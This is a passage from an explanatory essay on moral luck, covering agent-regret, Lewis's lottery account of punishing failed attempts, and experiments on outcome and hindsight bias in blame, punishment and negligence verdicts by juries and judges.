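An opponent can reply that Off-Target and Bullseye performed the same free action, whereas Sneezy performed none. Hartman says that this assumes what it needs to prove, unless someone can show independently that blame depends on free actions alone. Dana Nelkin raises a more damaging objection, doubting that Sneezy is less blameworthy than Off-Target. Circumstances seem to matter more clearly when we compare a Nazi collaborator with someone who emigrated in time and never faced the choice, but that pair is much less like Off-Target and Bullseye. The argument needs one example that is both convincing and closely parallel, and it is not clear that the three assassins provide it.

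Hartman also explains why equal blame seems right to so many people. Following John Greco, he separates a person's moral record, which is what they actually deserve praise or blame for, from their moral worth, which is how good or bad a person they are. The careless drivers have equal moral worth but different records, and he thinks people wrongly infer that one driver is no more to blame than the other because he is no worse a person. Hartman's view is close to Zimmerman's. Both think that the drivers are alike in one respect and that only one of them is responsible for a death, but they disagree about which of these facts determines the amount of blame.

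Those who think results affect blame also need to explain how much results count and how far the chain of results extends. Suppose the child reaches hospital alive and an unusually skilled surgeon saves her. It would be strange if the surgeon's talent made the driver less blameworthy, but if the child's death would have added to the driver's blame, her survival must make some difference. Steven Sverdlik has argued that it is not obvious how to explain this while respecting our intuitions.

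### Agent-regret

The driver in Williams's example runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams observes that we would expect him to feel something that a bystander would not, and calls this feeling agent-regret. It centres on the agent's thought that it would have been much better to have acted otherwise, and it may lead the agent to offer some kind of compensation. We would try to comfort the driver by telling him that it was not his fault, but Williams thinks this cannot remove "something special about his relation to this happening".

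Agent-regret differs from guilt because it does not require wrongdoing. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational*, describes it as distress at the bad consequences of acts for which we are causally but not morally responsible. A driver can therefore rightly feel it without being more to blame than a driver who hit nobody. Nagel likewise says that a faultless driver will feel terrible but will not have to reproach himself. A negligent driver can feel agent-regret about the death as well as guilt about the brakes. If so, the unlucky driver's greater distress need not mean that he deserves more blame.

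In *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), Susan Wolf adds that we can expect this response of people. She describes a nameless virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions beyond what justice requires, much as a generous person gives more than they owe. A driver who shrugged off the accident as mere bad luck would lack it. Moore objects that if the unlucky driver ought to blame himself more, we have no good reason to deny that he is more to blame. His objection has force if the proper response is self-blame, but less if it is sorrow, an apology or an offer of help, since none of these implies that the driver was at fault.

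Enoch and Marmor suspect that doubt about fault explains much of agent-regret, since a driver can always wonder whether he might have braked sooner. To remove the doubt, they imagine someone who must pull the correct one of two identical handles to save a hundred people, with no way to tell which it is. The person guesses wrongly and the people die. Enoch and Marmor think self-reproach here would be irrational, which suggests that the lorry driver's regret also depends on uncertainty. But the wrong handle does nothing, so the person only failed to prevent the deaths, whereas the lorry driver killed the child. People may find regret less fitting in the handle case for that reason.

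### Punishing failed attempts

Courts in many places punish attempted murder less than murder. This is an example of legal luck, which Herstein, in *Legal Luck*, describes as luck that affects a person's legal position, such as their rights, liabilities or guilt. The difference in punishment could be an injustice, or it could be justified even if the control principle is true of blame, because punishment has other purposes. Enoch, in *Luck Between Morality, Law, and Justice*, argues that if there is no moral luck, there should be no legal luck either. The Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws for American states, recommends punishing attempts and completed crimes equally for at least some offences.

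Lewis (1989), in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, examines the usual practice through two would-be murderers, Dee and Dum. Each shoots at an enemy with equal malice, but only Dee hits. Lewis finds no difference between them in wickedness or in the danger they pose to others. Punishing only Dee severely does not improve deterrence either, since nobody who attempts a murder makes a separate choice about whether to succeed.

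Lewis considers the argument that a successful crime deserves a heavier sentence because success is evidence of a wholehearted attempt. He agrees that success is some evidence of this, but finds it far too unreliable to treat as conclusive. If older criminals tended to be more determined than younger ones, age might be better evidence than success, but it would still be unjust to sentence people by their age.

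Lewis then offers his own rationale, in which the punishment for attempted murder is a lottery. Someone who exposed a victim to an 80% risk of death draws from eight short straws and two long ones. Someone who imposed a 40% risk draws from four short and six long. A short straw means death, and a long one means freedom. (Readers who oppose the death penalty can substitute another maximum sentence.) Everyone who imposed the same risk gets the same punishment, which is exposure to an equal risk.

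He changes this lottery in small steps that, he claims, make no difference to its justice:

- An official draws the straws before the trial and keeps the result secret.
- The official announces the result at once.
- Winners serve a short prison sentence, so that the trial still matters when everyone knows that the defendant will win.
- An exact re-enactment of the crime replaces the straws, and the criminal loses if the stand-in victim dies.
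- The original crime serves as its own re-enactment.

At the last step, criminals whose victims die receive the maximum penalty and those whose victims live receive a short sentence, which is the existing practice. It has an advantage over drawing straws, because the court never has to calculate the risk. But people easily misunderstand it, since the victim's death is both the harm done by the crime and what triggers the maximum penalty. They conclude that Dee is guiltier than Dum, when Dee has only lost the draw. Lewis points out that if the risk were known to be exactly 50%, the state could reverse the rule and execute the criminals whose victims survived.

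It is unclear whether the lottery is fair. In its favour, Lewis observes that we already use lotteries to share out burdens we cannot divide, and that we do not lengthen other prisoners' sentences when one of them develops lung cancer. Against it, the state deliberately lets chance decide which equally guilty people die and which go free. Lewis thinks that the lottery's defenders are winning the argument but that the lottery is probably unjust anyway, and he admits he cannot explain why. If he is right that the lottery and our existing practice of sentencing by results are equally just, anyone who finds drawing straws barbaric has a reason to object to that practice too.

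### What a rating can mean

Suppose someone has to rate what each careless driver did from 0 (terrible) to 10 (excellent), and the only instruction is "rate the action". The table shows how the rating depends on the rater's interpretation of that instruction.

| What the rater judges | If results cannot affect blame | If results can affect blame |
|---|---|---|
| The choice, given what the driver knew | Equal | Equal |
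| What the action reveals about the driver's character | Equal | Equal |
| How much blame the driver deserves | Equal | Worse for the driver who killed |
| What the driver has to answer for | Worse for the driver who killed | Worse for the driver who killed |
| The whole event, including the result | Worse for the driver who killed | Worse for the driver who killed |
| How severely others should respond | May differ, for other reasons | May differ, partly because blame differs |

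The philosophical dispute directly affects only the rows about blame and severity. Two raters who both reject moral luck can still give different ratings if one rates the choice and the other rates the event. A rater who accepts moral luck may give both drivers the same score for how well they chose.

The word "action" can have either of these readings. Lewis holds that Dee's and Dum's shots were alike as events, and that "killing" describes one of them by what it caused. Nagel says that how things turn out determines what a person has done. A rater who follows Lewis sees the two drivers' actions as the same kind, while a rater who follows Nagel sees that one driver missed a brake check and the other caused a death.

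Rating instructions have no neutral default. Telling raters to ignore the outcome directs them to the choice or the driver's character. Asking them to consider everything that happened directs them to the event, or to blame as people who accept moral luck understand it. If the instructions don't specify what to judge, each rater has to decide. One may give both drivers a 3 for a careless choice, while another gives the lucky driver a 3 and the unlucky one a 1 because a child died. Because the raters judged different things, the unlucky driver's average of 2 matches neither judgment.

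## The child in the bath: moral judgements made separately and side by side

Nagel assumed that people blame a careless driver who kills a child more than an equally careless driver who meets nobody. If most people do not, philosophers have less of a conflict to resolve. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery reported nine experiments on this assumption, which they call the Difference Intuition. They wanted to know whether people have this intuition only when they read about one agent, or also when they see a lucky and an unlucky agent together and can notice that the two differ only in luck.

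### One mother at a time

The first experiment used a story much like Nagel's example of the baby in the running bath. Anna is about to bathe her two-year-old son when the phone rings in the next room. She tells him to stand near the tub, believes he will, and leaves for five minutes. When she returns, he is dead, face down in the water. In the other version, a mother called Beth does the same and finds her son standing where she left him.

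Each of 196 people in the United States read one version and rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how wrong it was to leave the boy, how blameworthy the mother was for leaving him, how permissible it was, and how much punishment she deserved. People judged Anna more harshly than Beth. The difference was moderate for wrongness (d = 0.44) and blame (0.39) and large for punishment (0.79). The difference for permissibility (0.26) was small enough that it could be due to chance.

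These ratings show that outcomes affect moral judgements, as many earlier experiments had found. But nobody in this experiment compared the two mothers, so the ratings do not show that people accept the Difference Intuition. Someone who rated Anna's blameworthiness at 6 might well have given Beth a 6 too.

### Both mothers together

Kneer and Machery next gave both stories to 95 other people, with Anna's always first, and asked them to rate each mother. Most people gave both mothers the same rating on every question, though the majority was much smaller for punishment. The table compares the two experiments and adds a later one that used a story about two toymakers.

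| Judgement | Effect of outcome, one mother each (d) | Effect of outcome, both mothers (d) | Same rating for both mothers | Same rating for both toymakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% | 83% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% | 90% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% | 55% |

A small minority probably thinks the death made Anna more to blame than Beth. Kneer and Machery suggest that the few differences in how people rated the two mothers on wrongness or blame may be statistical noise. But random errors should favour Anna about as often as Beth, and the average ratings were still significantly worse for Anna.

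Some people may also have repeated their first rating to be consistent, as many of the students in 1988 reported doing. To avoid this, Kneer and Machery asked 89 people how far they agreed with statements such as "Anna is just as blameworthy as Beth for leaving her son". 87% agreed about blame and wrongness, 82% about permissibility, and 52% about punishment. Only 60% agreed *completely* about blame, so more than a quarter agreed with some reservation.

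In the toymaker story, John and Frank each switch to a paint supplier that has had trouble with lead. Each believes the problem is over and doesn't test the paint. John's paint contains lead and three children die, while Frank's is safe. When 254 people read about one toymaker each, the outcome again had a much larger effect on punishment (d = 1.07) than on wrongness (0.36) or blame (0.33). The table gives the percentages for the 320 people who judged both toymakers. Results were similar when another 140 people read about a single toymaker and judged him under two possible endings.

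Kneer and Machery also asked about the general case, in which two people do exactly the same thing in the same frame of mind and chance alone makes one of them cause great harm. Of 121 people who had not read any of the stories, about three quarters agreed that the two were equally blameworthy and had acted equally wrongly, and just over half agreed that they deserved equal punishment. These people had given no earlier ratings, so a wish to look consistent cannot explain why most of them favoured equal blame.

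The share of people who blame the lucky and unlucky agents equally depends on the story. Kneer and Skoczeń described two farmers who spend their flood-protection budget on refurbishing their workers' kitchens. One farm stays dry, and on the other a flood kills a worker and his two children. Of 84 people who judged both farmers, more than 60% gave them equal blame and 49% gave them equal punishment. In a second story, about drivers who speed through a usually deserted intersection, the figures were 86% and 48%. Comparing cases therefore weakens the effect of luck on blame but does not always remove it. The same may hold for raters who compare two AI answers that differ only by luck.

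### How the outcome affects the judgement

Several theories could explain why people who read only about Anna judge her more harshly. The simplest is that a bad outcome directly makes an action seem worse. Another is that people attribute their own knowledge to Anna. They have read that the boy drowned, so they assume she must have had some idea that he would. A third is that hindsight bias makes people think Anna should have seen the danger, so she seems more negligent and therefore more to blame. The last two effects are indirect, and either could operate alongside the direct one.

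Kneer and Machery tested these theories with 566 people, each of whom read one version of the bath story and rated either wrongness or punishment. They then said to what extent the mother knew or believed that an accident would happen or was likely, and to what extent she should have believed it was likely. They also estimated the probability of an accident.

People attributed about as much foresight to Anna as to Beth. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that the mother knew an accident would happen was 2.22 for Anna and 2.25 for Beth. But they agreed more strongly that Anna should have believed an accident was likely (5.72 versus 5.18), and they put the probability of an accident at 59% when the boy had drowned and 47% when he had not.

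Kneer and Machery then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a gap between two groups can be explained by their different answers to another question. The different probability estimates accounted for nearly all of the gap in negligence, and negligence accounted for part of the gap in wrongness and punishment. In the toymaker story, the remaining effect on wrongness and blame was not statistically significant after accounting for negligence and probability, but a substantial direct effect on punishment remained.

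They conclude that the effect on blame and wrongness results mainly from hindsight bias. They call it a performance error, meaning a slip in applying a standard that people hold. Similarly, readers often stumble over "The old man the boat", although on reflection they can see that it is grammatical.

Mediation analysis cannot show which judgement came first. The 566 people gave their moral verdict before they estimated the risk, so some may have raised the estimate to justify the verdict. Kneer and Skoczeń reversed the order, asking first about probability, then negligence, then blame and punishment. The outcome again affected blame through probability and negligence. This makes after-the-fact justification a less likely explanation, although asking about risk first may have led people to base their blame on their estimates.

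Young, Nichols and Saxe proposed a different explanation in 2010. They argued that the main reason people blame unlucky agents more is that those agents' beliefs turn out to be false. Anna was wrong that her son would stay by the tub, and Beth was right. Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* describes a similar case in which no harm followed. People blamed a father called Mitch more when he was wrong about his son staying put than when he was right.

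Kneer and Machery set this explanation aside for two reasons, but neither is convincing for the stories they used. They say that it applies only when the agent has a definite belief about the outcome, and that negligent people often have not thought about the risk. But in both the bath story and the toymaker story, the agent explicitly has such a belief. Kneer and Machery also point out that people attributed the same beliefs to lucky and unlucky agents. But they asked how strongly the mother expected an accident, and even if Anna expected one no more than Beth did, Anna could still be the only one who was mistaken.

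### Separating harm from negligence

Most experiments on moral luck vary the outcome without describing how careful the agent was, so participants have to guess. Nobes and Martin (2021), in *They Should Have Known Better*, supplied this information in a story that Justin Martin and Fiery Cushman had written. In the story, Cynthia drives through a large pile of leaves because her younger brother asks her to. The pile hides either some sticks or two children, whom the car kills. Some of the 343 participants read nothing about how careful Cynthia was, and the others read that she was not negligent, negligent, or reckless.

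The only case in which most people sent Cynthia to jail was when she was at fault and the children died. When she was negligent or reckless but hit only sticks, 4 of 84 people gave her at least a few weeks in jail. When she was not negligent but killed the children, 14 of 41 did. When she was negligent or reckless and killed them, 71 of 89 did. On scales from 0 to 10, the deaths raised punishment by 5.35 points but blame by only 0.94. People who knew nothing about how careful Cynthia had been blamed her about as much as those who read that she was negligent, which suggests that they assumed she was negligent.

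Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, varied both factors in a story from earlier research. Peter Garmess comes home early and hears noises upstairs, although he knows his family is away. He takes a weapon, sees a shadow move in his daughter's bedroom and kills the person there. The victim turns out to be either a burglar or his daughter's boyfriend, and the weapon is either a baseball bat or a gun.

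The 300 participants, most of them British, gave Garmess 2.00 points more punishment on a scale from 0 to 10 when he killed the boyfriend. They also thought him more negligent, which accounted for 1.66 of those points. The direct effect was 0.31 points and could have been due to chance. Blame was 1.12 points higher, and the difference in perceived negligence accounted for more than all of it, so among people who thought Garmess equally negligent, those who read about the boyfriend blamed him slightly *less*.

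Killing a burglar is still a bad result, so a second experiment, with 241 people, contrasted the boyfriend's death with an ending in which the burglar escapes unharmed. Nobes and colleagues also added a version in which Garmess has no weapon and only calls out, which startles the visitor on the stairs. If the visitor is the boyfriend, he falls and dies. People considered the unarmed Garmess hardly negligent (1.3 out of 10, against 5.1 with the bat and 7.0 with the gun). The boyfriend's death raised all their judgements of Garmess when he was armed, but had no significant effect on any of them when he was unarmed.

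The largest effect was on punishment, and this time most of it was direct. People seldom punished an armed Garmess if the burglar escaped, even when they thought him negligent. Nobes and colleagues describe the rule as punishing an accident only if the agent was negligent and the result was bad. This is close to Nagel's suggestion that people multiply fault by the seriousness of the outcome, but it fits punishment much better than blame. The rule mainly benefits lucky people, because careless agents who do no harm escape the punishment given to equally careless agents who do.

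Some psychologists, including Mark Alicke, think people first decide whom to blame, then justify the blame by calling that person negligent. Nobes and colleagues answer that changing how carefully Garmess behaved changed how harshly people judged him. This shows that negligence affects blame, but people who already want to blame him for the death could still exaggerate his negligence. Nobes and colleagues accept that judgements of blame and negligence may each affect the other.

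Nobes and colleagues also question whether hindsight bias is the right explanation. At first, most readers probably assume, as Garmess does, that the noises come from a burglar. Readers who learn that he was right may never consider that the visitor could have been innocent. Readers who learn that he killed the boyfriend have to consider it, and may then notice that he could have called out first. Nobes and colleagues regard this as reasonable updating. It would also explain why comparing two cases reduces the effect, since everyone then knows both possibilities.

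The side-by-side results therefore fit both explanations. If hindsight bias is responsible, people who read about the death exaggerate the risk, whereas if Nobes and colleagues are right, people who read about the burglar overlook a risk that was always there, and the harsher verdict is better informed. Their updating account suits the Garmess story best, because the ending reveals a possibility the reader may have missed. It suits the bath story less well, because anyone who reads that a mother left a two-year-old beside a full bath can see what might go wrong.

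### Blame and punishment

Cushman had proposed in 2008 that moral judgement involves two processes. One assesses what the agent intended and believed, and the other assesses the harm the agent caused. In his model, judgements of wrongness and permissibility depend mainly on the first process, while blame and punishment depend on both. In one of his stories, Jenny accidentally burns her partner's hand while welding in a sculpture class. People thought she deserved much more blame and punishment than when nobody was hurt, but did not consider her action much more wrong. Cynthia's case brings the two processes into conflict, since she meant no harm but killed two children.

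The later experiments support the model for punishment but mostly not for blame. In the bath, toymaker, leaf-pile and Garmess stories, people's ratings of blame resembled their ratings of wrongness more than their ratings of punishment. The model also does not include negligence as a separate factor, although negligence strongly affected all three ratings.

The conflicting results for blame may come from the wording of the questions. Cushman asked how much *blame* the agent deserved, while Kneer and Machery asked how *blameworthy* the agent was for a particular action, such as leaving the boy alone. Nobes and colleagues suggest that people may take Cushman's question to be about the outcome. For example, a reckless driver who hits nobody is blameworthy for driving recklessly, but there is no injury to blame her for.

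It is less clear why punishment depends so much on results. Nobes and colleagues speculate that the urge to punish people who cause harm developed because it discourages them from causing more, even if those who feel the urge are thinking only of retribution.

### Other countries

Nearly all of these participants were American or British, and Kneer and Machery warn that their results may not hold elsewhere. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) and Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) compared moral judgements across cultures. In one of their stories, a man trips at a crowded party and his hand hits a seated guest, bruising the guest's eye. McNamara and colleagues found that the Yasawan people of Fiji judged accidental harms like this more severely than failed attempts to cause harm, and concluded that Yasawans give more weight to outcomes than to intentions.

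Nobes and colleagues think Yasawans may instead be especially strict about carelessness, and so condemn the man for not looking where he was going. Neither study measured how negligent people thought he was, so the data do not show whether this explanation is right.

Local ideas about carelessness may also explain why the Garmess story's results differed between countries. In a Canadian experiment, the victim's identity affected blame only when Garmess used a gun. In an American one it affected blame whichever weapon he used, and in the first British experiment only when he used a bat. Nobes and colleagues point out that guns are rare in Britain, and that many of their participants may therefore have thought keeping one at home so dangerous that the victim's identity made little difference to blame.

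### Does the puzzle disappear?

Kneer and Machery argue that if very few people accept the Difference Intuition, it does not conflict with the control principle, and so there is no general puzzle about luck in results. Their evidence does count against Nagel's claim that people could say in advance how their verdict would depend on the outcome. When Kneer and Machery described one toymaker and two possible endings, most people blamed him equally in both.

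Their question about blame may still have missed part of what philosophers disagree about. It asked how blameworthy Anna was "for leaving her son alone", which Beth did too. Someone could answer that they were equally blameworthy for leaving and still think that Anna was also to blame for a death. The abstract question avoids this problem because it asks only whether both people are equally blameworthy, and most people still agreed that they were.

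One philosophical objection is that the puzzle remains even if all the survey results are right, because the principles people endorse when they think about morality can differ from the commitments that appear in how they habitually treat one another. Side-by-side surveys measure the principles. Nagel already believed that people find the control principle convincing, so we should expect them to endorse it. On this reading, his puzzle is that their practice conflicts with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that "everyday judgments and practices" seem to commit us to moral luck.

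Kneer and Machery can reply that a practice based on a mistake about probability is no evidence for moral luck. The strength of this reply depends on how much of the practice the mistake explains. When Kneer and Skoczeń's participants learned from an expert that the chance of a flood had been 5%, they no longer judged the unlucky farmer significantly more negligent than the lucky one, but they still blamed her somewhat more (d = 0.38). So at least some of the effect on blame seems to have another source.

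Judgements about punishment are harder to explain away, because about half of the people who compared the cases still thought the unlucky agent deserved more punishment. Kneer and Machery are not puzzled by this, since punishment can serve other purposes, such as deterrence. But they had asked how much punishment each person *deserves*, and even if a longer sentence for Anna would deter other parents, it is not obvious that she deserves it more than Beth does. If people took the word literally, many of them believe that luck affects what a person deserves.

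## The negligence trial: judging a risk after the harm

Jurors in a negligence case, much like the people who read only about Anna, know that something bad happened and have to decide how careful someone was beforehand. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, explain that a person who sues for negligence in the United States must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage. A breach depends on what the defendant knew or should have known before the damage occurred. But without the damage there would be no case, so if a hundred cities each ignore a 9% risk of flooding, juries will hear only about the nine or so that flood.

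The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a judgment that the American judge Learned Hand wrote in 1947. Let P be the probability of an injury, L the loss it would cause, and B the cost of preventing it. Someone who omits the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

The burden of taking precautions (B) and the severity of the injury (L) are often easy to establish, even after an accident. The probability of the injury (P) is harder, because jurors have to work out how likely it looked before it happened.

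### Recovering the earlier view

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes experiments on whether people can do this. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. For each of the other four groups, the passage ended with a sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of these groups read something false.

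In one run of the experiment, students who did not know how the war ended gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory. Those who had read that the British won gave them 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. In every one, students rated an outcome as more probable if they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The effect on the odds was greatest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely, so it may be large in negligence cases, since most accidents are unlikely.

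The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British won thought it highly relevant that British officers had become cautious after some early defeats, while those who read that the Gurkas won thought this much less relevant. An old memo warning of a danger could seem more important in the same way once the danger has caused harm.

In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more probable than did people who had not been told it. In the third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known what happened. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not.

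Fischhoff accepted that nobody can say what the correct probability of a single war's outcome was, so students in the first experiment might have learned something from knowing how the war ended. This is close to Hedden's defence of hindsight. The defence is weaker for the third experiment, where participants judged what other people had thought. That experiment is also the closest to a juror's task, because a juror must imagine how a risk looked to someone who did not know the result.

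FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failures. The successful one repeated the second experiment with 890 people. But the evidence for hindsight bias is much broader than Fischhoff's work. Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues (2020), in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability*, cite two meta-analyses, which combine many studies, with average effects of d = 0.39 and 0.35. These effects are modest but can be enough to change a verdict.

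### How a flood turns care into negligence

Kamin and Rachlinski tested this with 76 Stanford students, who watched slides and listened to actors for about half an hour. In the scenario, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge that nobody needs to raise in winter, but ice or debris could catch under it and dam the river. An operator on duty all winter would cost $100,000 a year and could prevent a flood by raising the bridge. A flood would do about $1,000,000 of damage.

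Twenty-five students heard the evidence at a planning meeting and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The other 51 heard almost identical evidence at a trial, but in their version the city had not hired anyone, a loose barge and some ice had blocked the river, and the resulting flood had damaged a bakery. Both groups learned that the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly probability of a preventable flood was above 10%. The judge told the trial group to use the probability as it stood when the city made its decision.

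In the planning meeting group, 24% of the students wanted to hire the operator, so about three quarters made the same choice as the city. In the trial group, 57% held the city liable for that choice.

Kamin and Rachlinski give average probabilities for the students on each side of the question. Combined, these average about 9% before the flood and 13% after it. The table applies Hand's formula to these two figures.

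| | Before the flood | After the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a flood each year (P) | 9% | 13% |
| Damage from a flood (L) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected damage each year (P × L) | $90,000 | $130,000 |
| Cost of the operator (B) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Not hiring the operator was | Reasonable | Negligent |

A difference of four percentage points changes the result because the decision was close. Not hiring an operator would have been reasonable by either estimate if one had cost $200,000, and negligent by either at $50,000. Hindsight changes the verdict only when the cost of the precaution lies between the two estimates of expected damage. The defendants most at risk of being wrongly found negligent are therefore those who made a close decision correctly.

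Such errors would also affect people who never go to court. If juries regularly treat a 9% risk as 13%, a city that wants to avoid liability has a reason to spend up to $130,000 a year to prevent $90,000 of expected damage. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that the usual economic defence of negligence law assumes that juries' errors are random. Errors that nearly always go against the defendant would lead people to overspend on safety.

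The experiment does not prove that the students' estimates caused their verdicts. Students who reached the same conclusion gave similar probabilities whether they judged before or after the flood. Those in favour of the operator averaged 16% and 18%, and those against averaged about 7% in both groups. Some students may have decided whether the city was at fault and then chosen a number on the matching side of 10%. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that they cannot rule this out. But in later experiments on negligence, judged probability accounted for much of the outcome's effect on blame, which makes it more plausible that the estimates influenced the verdicts.

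They also mention that the planners might be the ones who were wrong, since people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. The students at the trial could then have been nearer the truth, but that would not help the city, because the legal standard is what seemed reasonable at the time. A trial may also encourage people to look for someone to blame, unlike a planning meeting. The students at the trial were told nothing about the burden of proof, which may have made them more willing to find against the city, and they decided alone, whereas a real jury discusses the case.

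### Ways to reduce the effect

The judge also warned about half of the students at the trial that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. The city's lawyer asked them to imagine that there had been no flood and an operator had sat idle all winter. Of these students, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard no warning. According to Kamin and Rachlinski, researchers had already found that asking people to try harder, or paying them for unbiased answers, does not help either.

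Kneer and Skoczeń had more success. They used their stories about the farmer without flood protection and the speeding driver. Besides showing some people the lucky and unlucky agents side by side, they tried three methods on people who judged only one:

- **Estimating first:** participants estimated the probability of harm before they learned the ending.
- **Reading both endings:** participants read a harmless ending and a harmful one, then learned which had happened.
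- **Hearing an expert:** an expert witness stated how probable the harm had been beforehand, which for the flood was 5%.

The table gives the effect of a bad outcome on blame and deserved punishment, in Cohen's d. Each group in the farm story had between 84 and 321 people.

| Method | Farmer: blame | Farmer: punishment | Driver: blame | Driver: punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.52 | 1.45 |
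| Estimating first | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Reading both endings | 0.48 | 0.44 | Not significant | 0.91 |
| Hearing an expert | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| Judging both agents side by side | 0.49 | 0.63 | Below 0.28 | 0.74 |

When Kneer and Skoczeń combined the two stories, having people estimate the probability of harm before they learned the outcome did not significantly reduce the outcome's effect on blame, negligence or the objective probability of harm, though it did reduce the effect on punishment. People apparently revise their estimates once they know the ending, even if they have just written them down. The other three methods significantly reduced the effect on all four judgements. In the farmer story, reading both endings or hearing the expert cut the effects on blame and punishment by roughly half or more. None of the methods removed the effect on punishment, which fits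 the earlier evidence that many people think punishment *should* depend on results.

Kamin and Rachlinski suspected that the judge's request to imagine other outcomes failed because their students had not done as the judge asked. In earlier experiments that succeeded, people had to state reasons why something else might have happened. Kneer and Skoczeń's participants did not have to imagine anything, because they had the other ending in front of them. If this explains why reading both endings worked, a lawyer who describes in detail the winter in which nothing happened may achieve more than a judge who gives a general warning.

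The expert's figure made the largest difference to judgements of probability. People who read it thought a flood had been about equally likely whether or not one occurred (d = 0.10, compared with 0.66 without the expert), but more than half still put the probability above the 5% they had just read. The method also relies on the expert being right. In the experiment, the figure was correct by design, but a real expert usually knows about the flood and may share the jury's bias. In American and British courts, each side also chooses its own experts. Because expert testimony has so much influence, Kneer and Skoczeń suggest that it should reflect the scientific consensus.

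The figures in the table measure the gap between judgements of lucky and unlucky people. A method can narrow that gap by making people harsher towards the lucky or more lenient towards the unlucky. If it only made people harsher towards the lucky farmer, it would look successful in the table but would not help a defendant whose workers had drowned.

### Are judges less biased than jurors?

Professional judges also show hindsight bias, despite having training and experience that jurors lack. *Inside the Judicial Mind* reports tests of 167 American federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgement, including hindsight bias. Each error significantly affected their decisions. The judges seemed somewhat less prone than lay people to two of the errors, but not to hindsight bias.

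Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, who gave a criminal case to 84 young German judges with one to eight years of trial experience. The judges who knew what harm had followed thought it more foreseeable, and were more likely to find the defendant negligent, than those who did not know. Oeberst and Goeckenjan argue that careful thought does not protect against hindsight bias, because the bias comes from trying to explain why something happened. People look for causes that led to the known result and neglect facts that pointed to a different one.

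The largest study of professionals concerns company directors. Strohmaier and colleagues recruited 1,729 insolvency lawyers, accountants, judges and other specialists for two experiments. In the first, participants read about a chief executive's risky plan to save a failing company, and about half also read that the company went bankrupt. Among the 633 whose answers counted, those who did not know the result put the probability of bankruptcy at 48% on average, compared with 52% among those who knew it. The two groups differed much more in their opinion of the plan. On an 11-point scale, on which higher numbers meant a worse plan, the average was 4.8 for those who did not know the result and 6.2 for those who did.

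Since the estimated risk hardly changed, hindsight bias probably explains little of the lower opinion of the plan. Some of the drop may be direct outcome bias, and some may be a reasonable guess that the plan had faults the description left out. Ratings of the plan fell almost twice as far among people with a strong belief in free will. Strohmaier and colleagues take this as a sign that a wish to blame someone contributes to the effect, since other studies have linked belief in free will to support for harsher punishment.

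Few studies compare judges with lay people directly, and their results conflict. Strohmaier and colleagues cite one study in which judges showed less hindsight bias than mock jurors, and another in which judges deciding whether the police had good grounds for a search ignored what the search had found. One of the meta-analyses they cite found no difference between experts and others. Judges may therefore do better on some questions, particularly those they have often practised, but a trial without a jury does not eliminate hindsight bias.

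### What courts do about hindsight

The most direct remedy is to keep the outcome from the jury. *Hindsight Evidence* describes *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), in which a police officer approached a car carrying a robbery suspect and shot the driver, who had reached into his coat. The driver was unarmed, but a majority of the federal appeals court ruled that the jury should not learn this, because the officer had not known it when he fired. Most courts have since followed that ruling in similar cases.

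The dissenting judges replied that the driver's lack of a gun could help the jury decide what the officer had seen. The officer described a quick movement, as if the driver were reaching for a gun, but other witnesses disputed this. A man with no gun is less likely to move as if he were drawing one. In Baron and Hershey's terms, the outcome was evidence about Actor Information, so withholding it protected the jury from bias but also deprived them of useful evidence. If everyone had agreed on how the driver moved, knowing that he was unarmed would not have helped the jury judge the officer's decision.

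American judges can keep evidence from a jury if its power to mislead outweighs its value. A separate rule covers safety measures that a defendant takes after an accident. If Duluth had hired an operator the following winter, for example, the bakery could not have used this to prove that the city had been negligent. But neither rule can keep the harm itself from the jury, because a person suing for negligence has to prove that it happened.

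Splitting the trial might avoid this problem. One jury would decide whether the defendant had acted reasonably without hearing how things turned out, and the question of harm would come later. Courts often separate liability from damages, and Kamin and Rachlinski cite research suggesting that this may reduce the liability that juries assign. But they knew of no court that had split a trial to conceal the outcome. Jurors would probably guess that there had been an accident anyway, since planners' decisions rarely end up in court without one.

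German law seems to rule out splitting. As Palo Alto University explains, only the judge in charge may limit the information available to the court, and negligence offences require proof that the defendant caused a foreseeable harm. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest a narrower measure, giving an expert witness only the information that the defendant had at the time. In a malpractice case, the expert would read the patient's file up to the operation and assess the decision without knowing whether the patient survived. This would also make hindsight less likely to distort the expert's own estimate of the risk, though it could not work in a case that has been widely reported.

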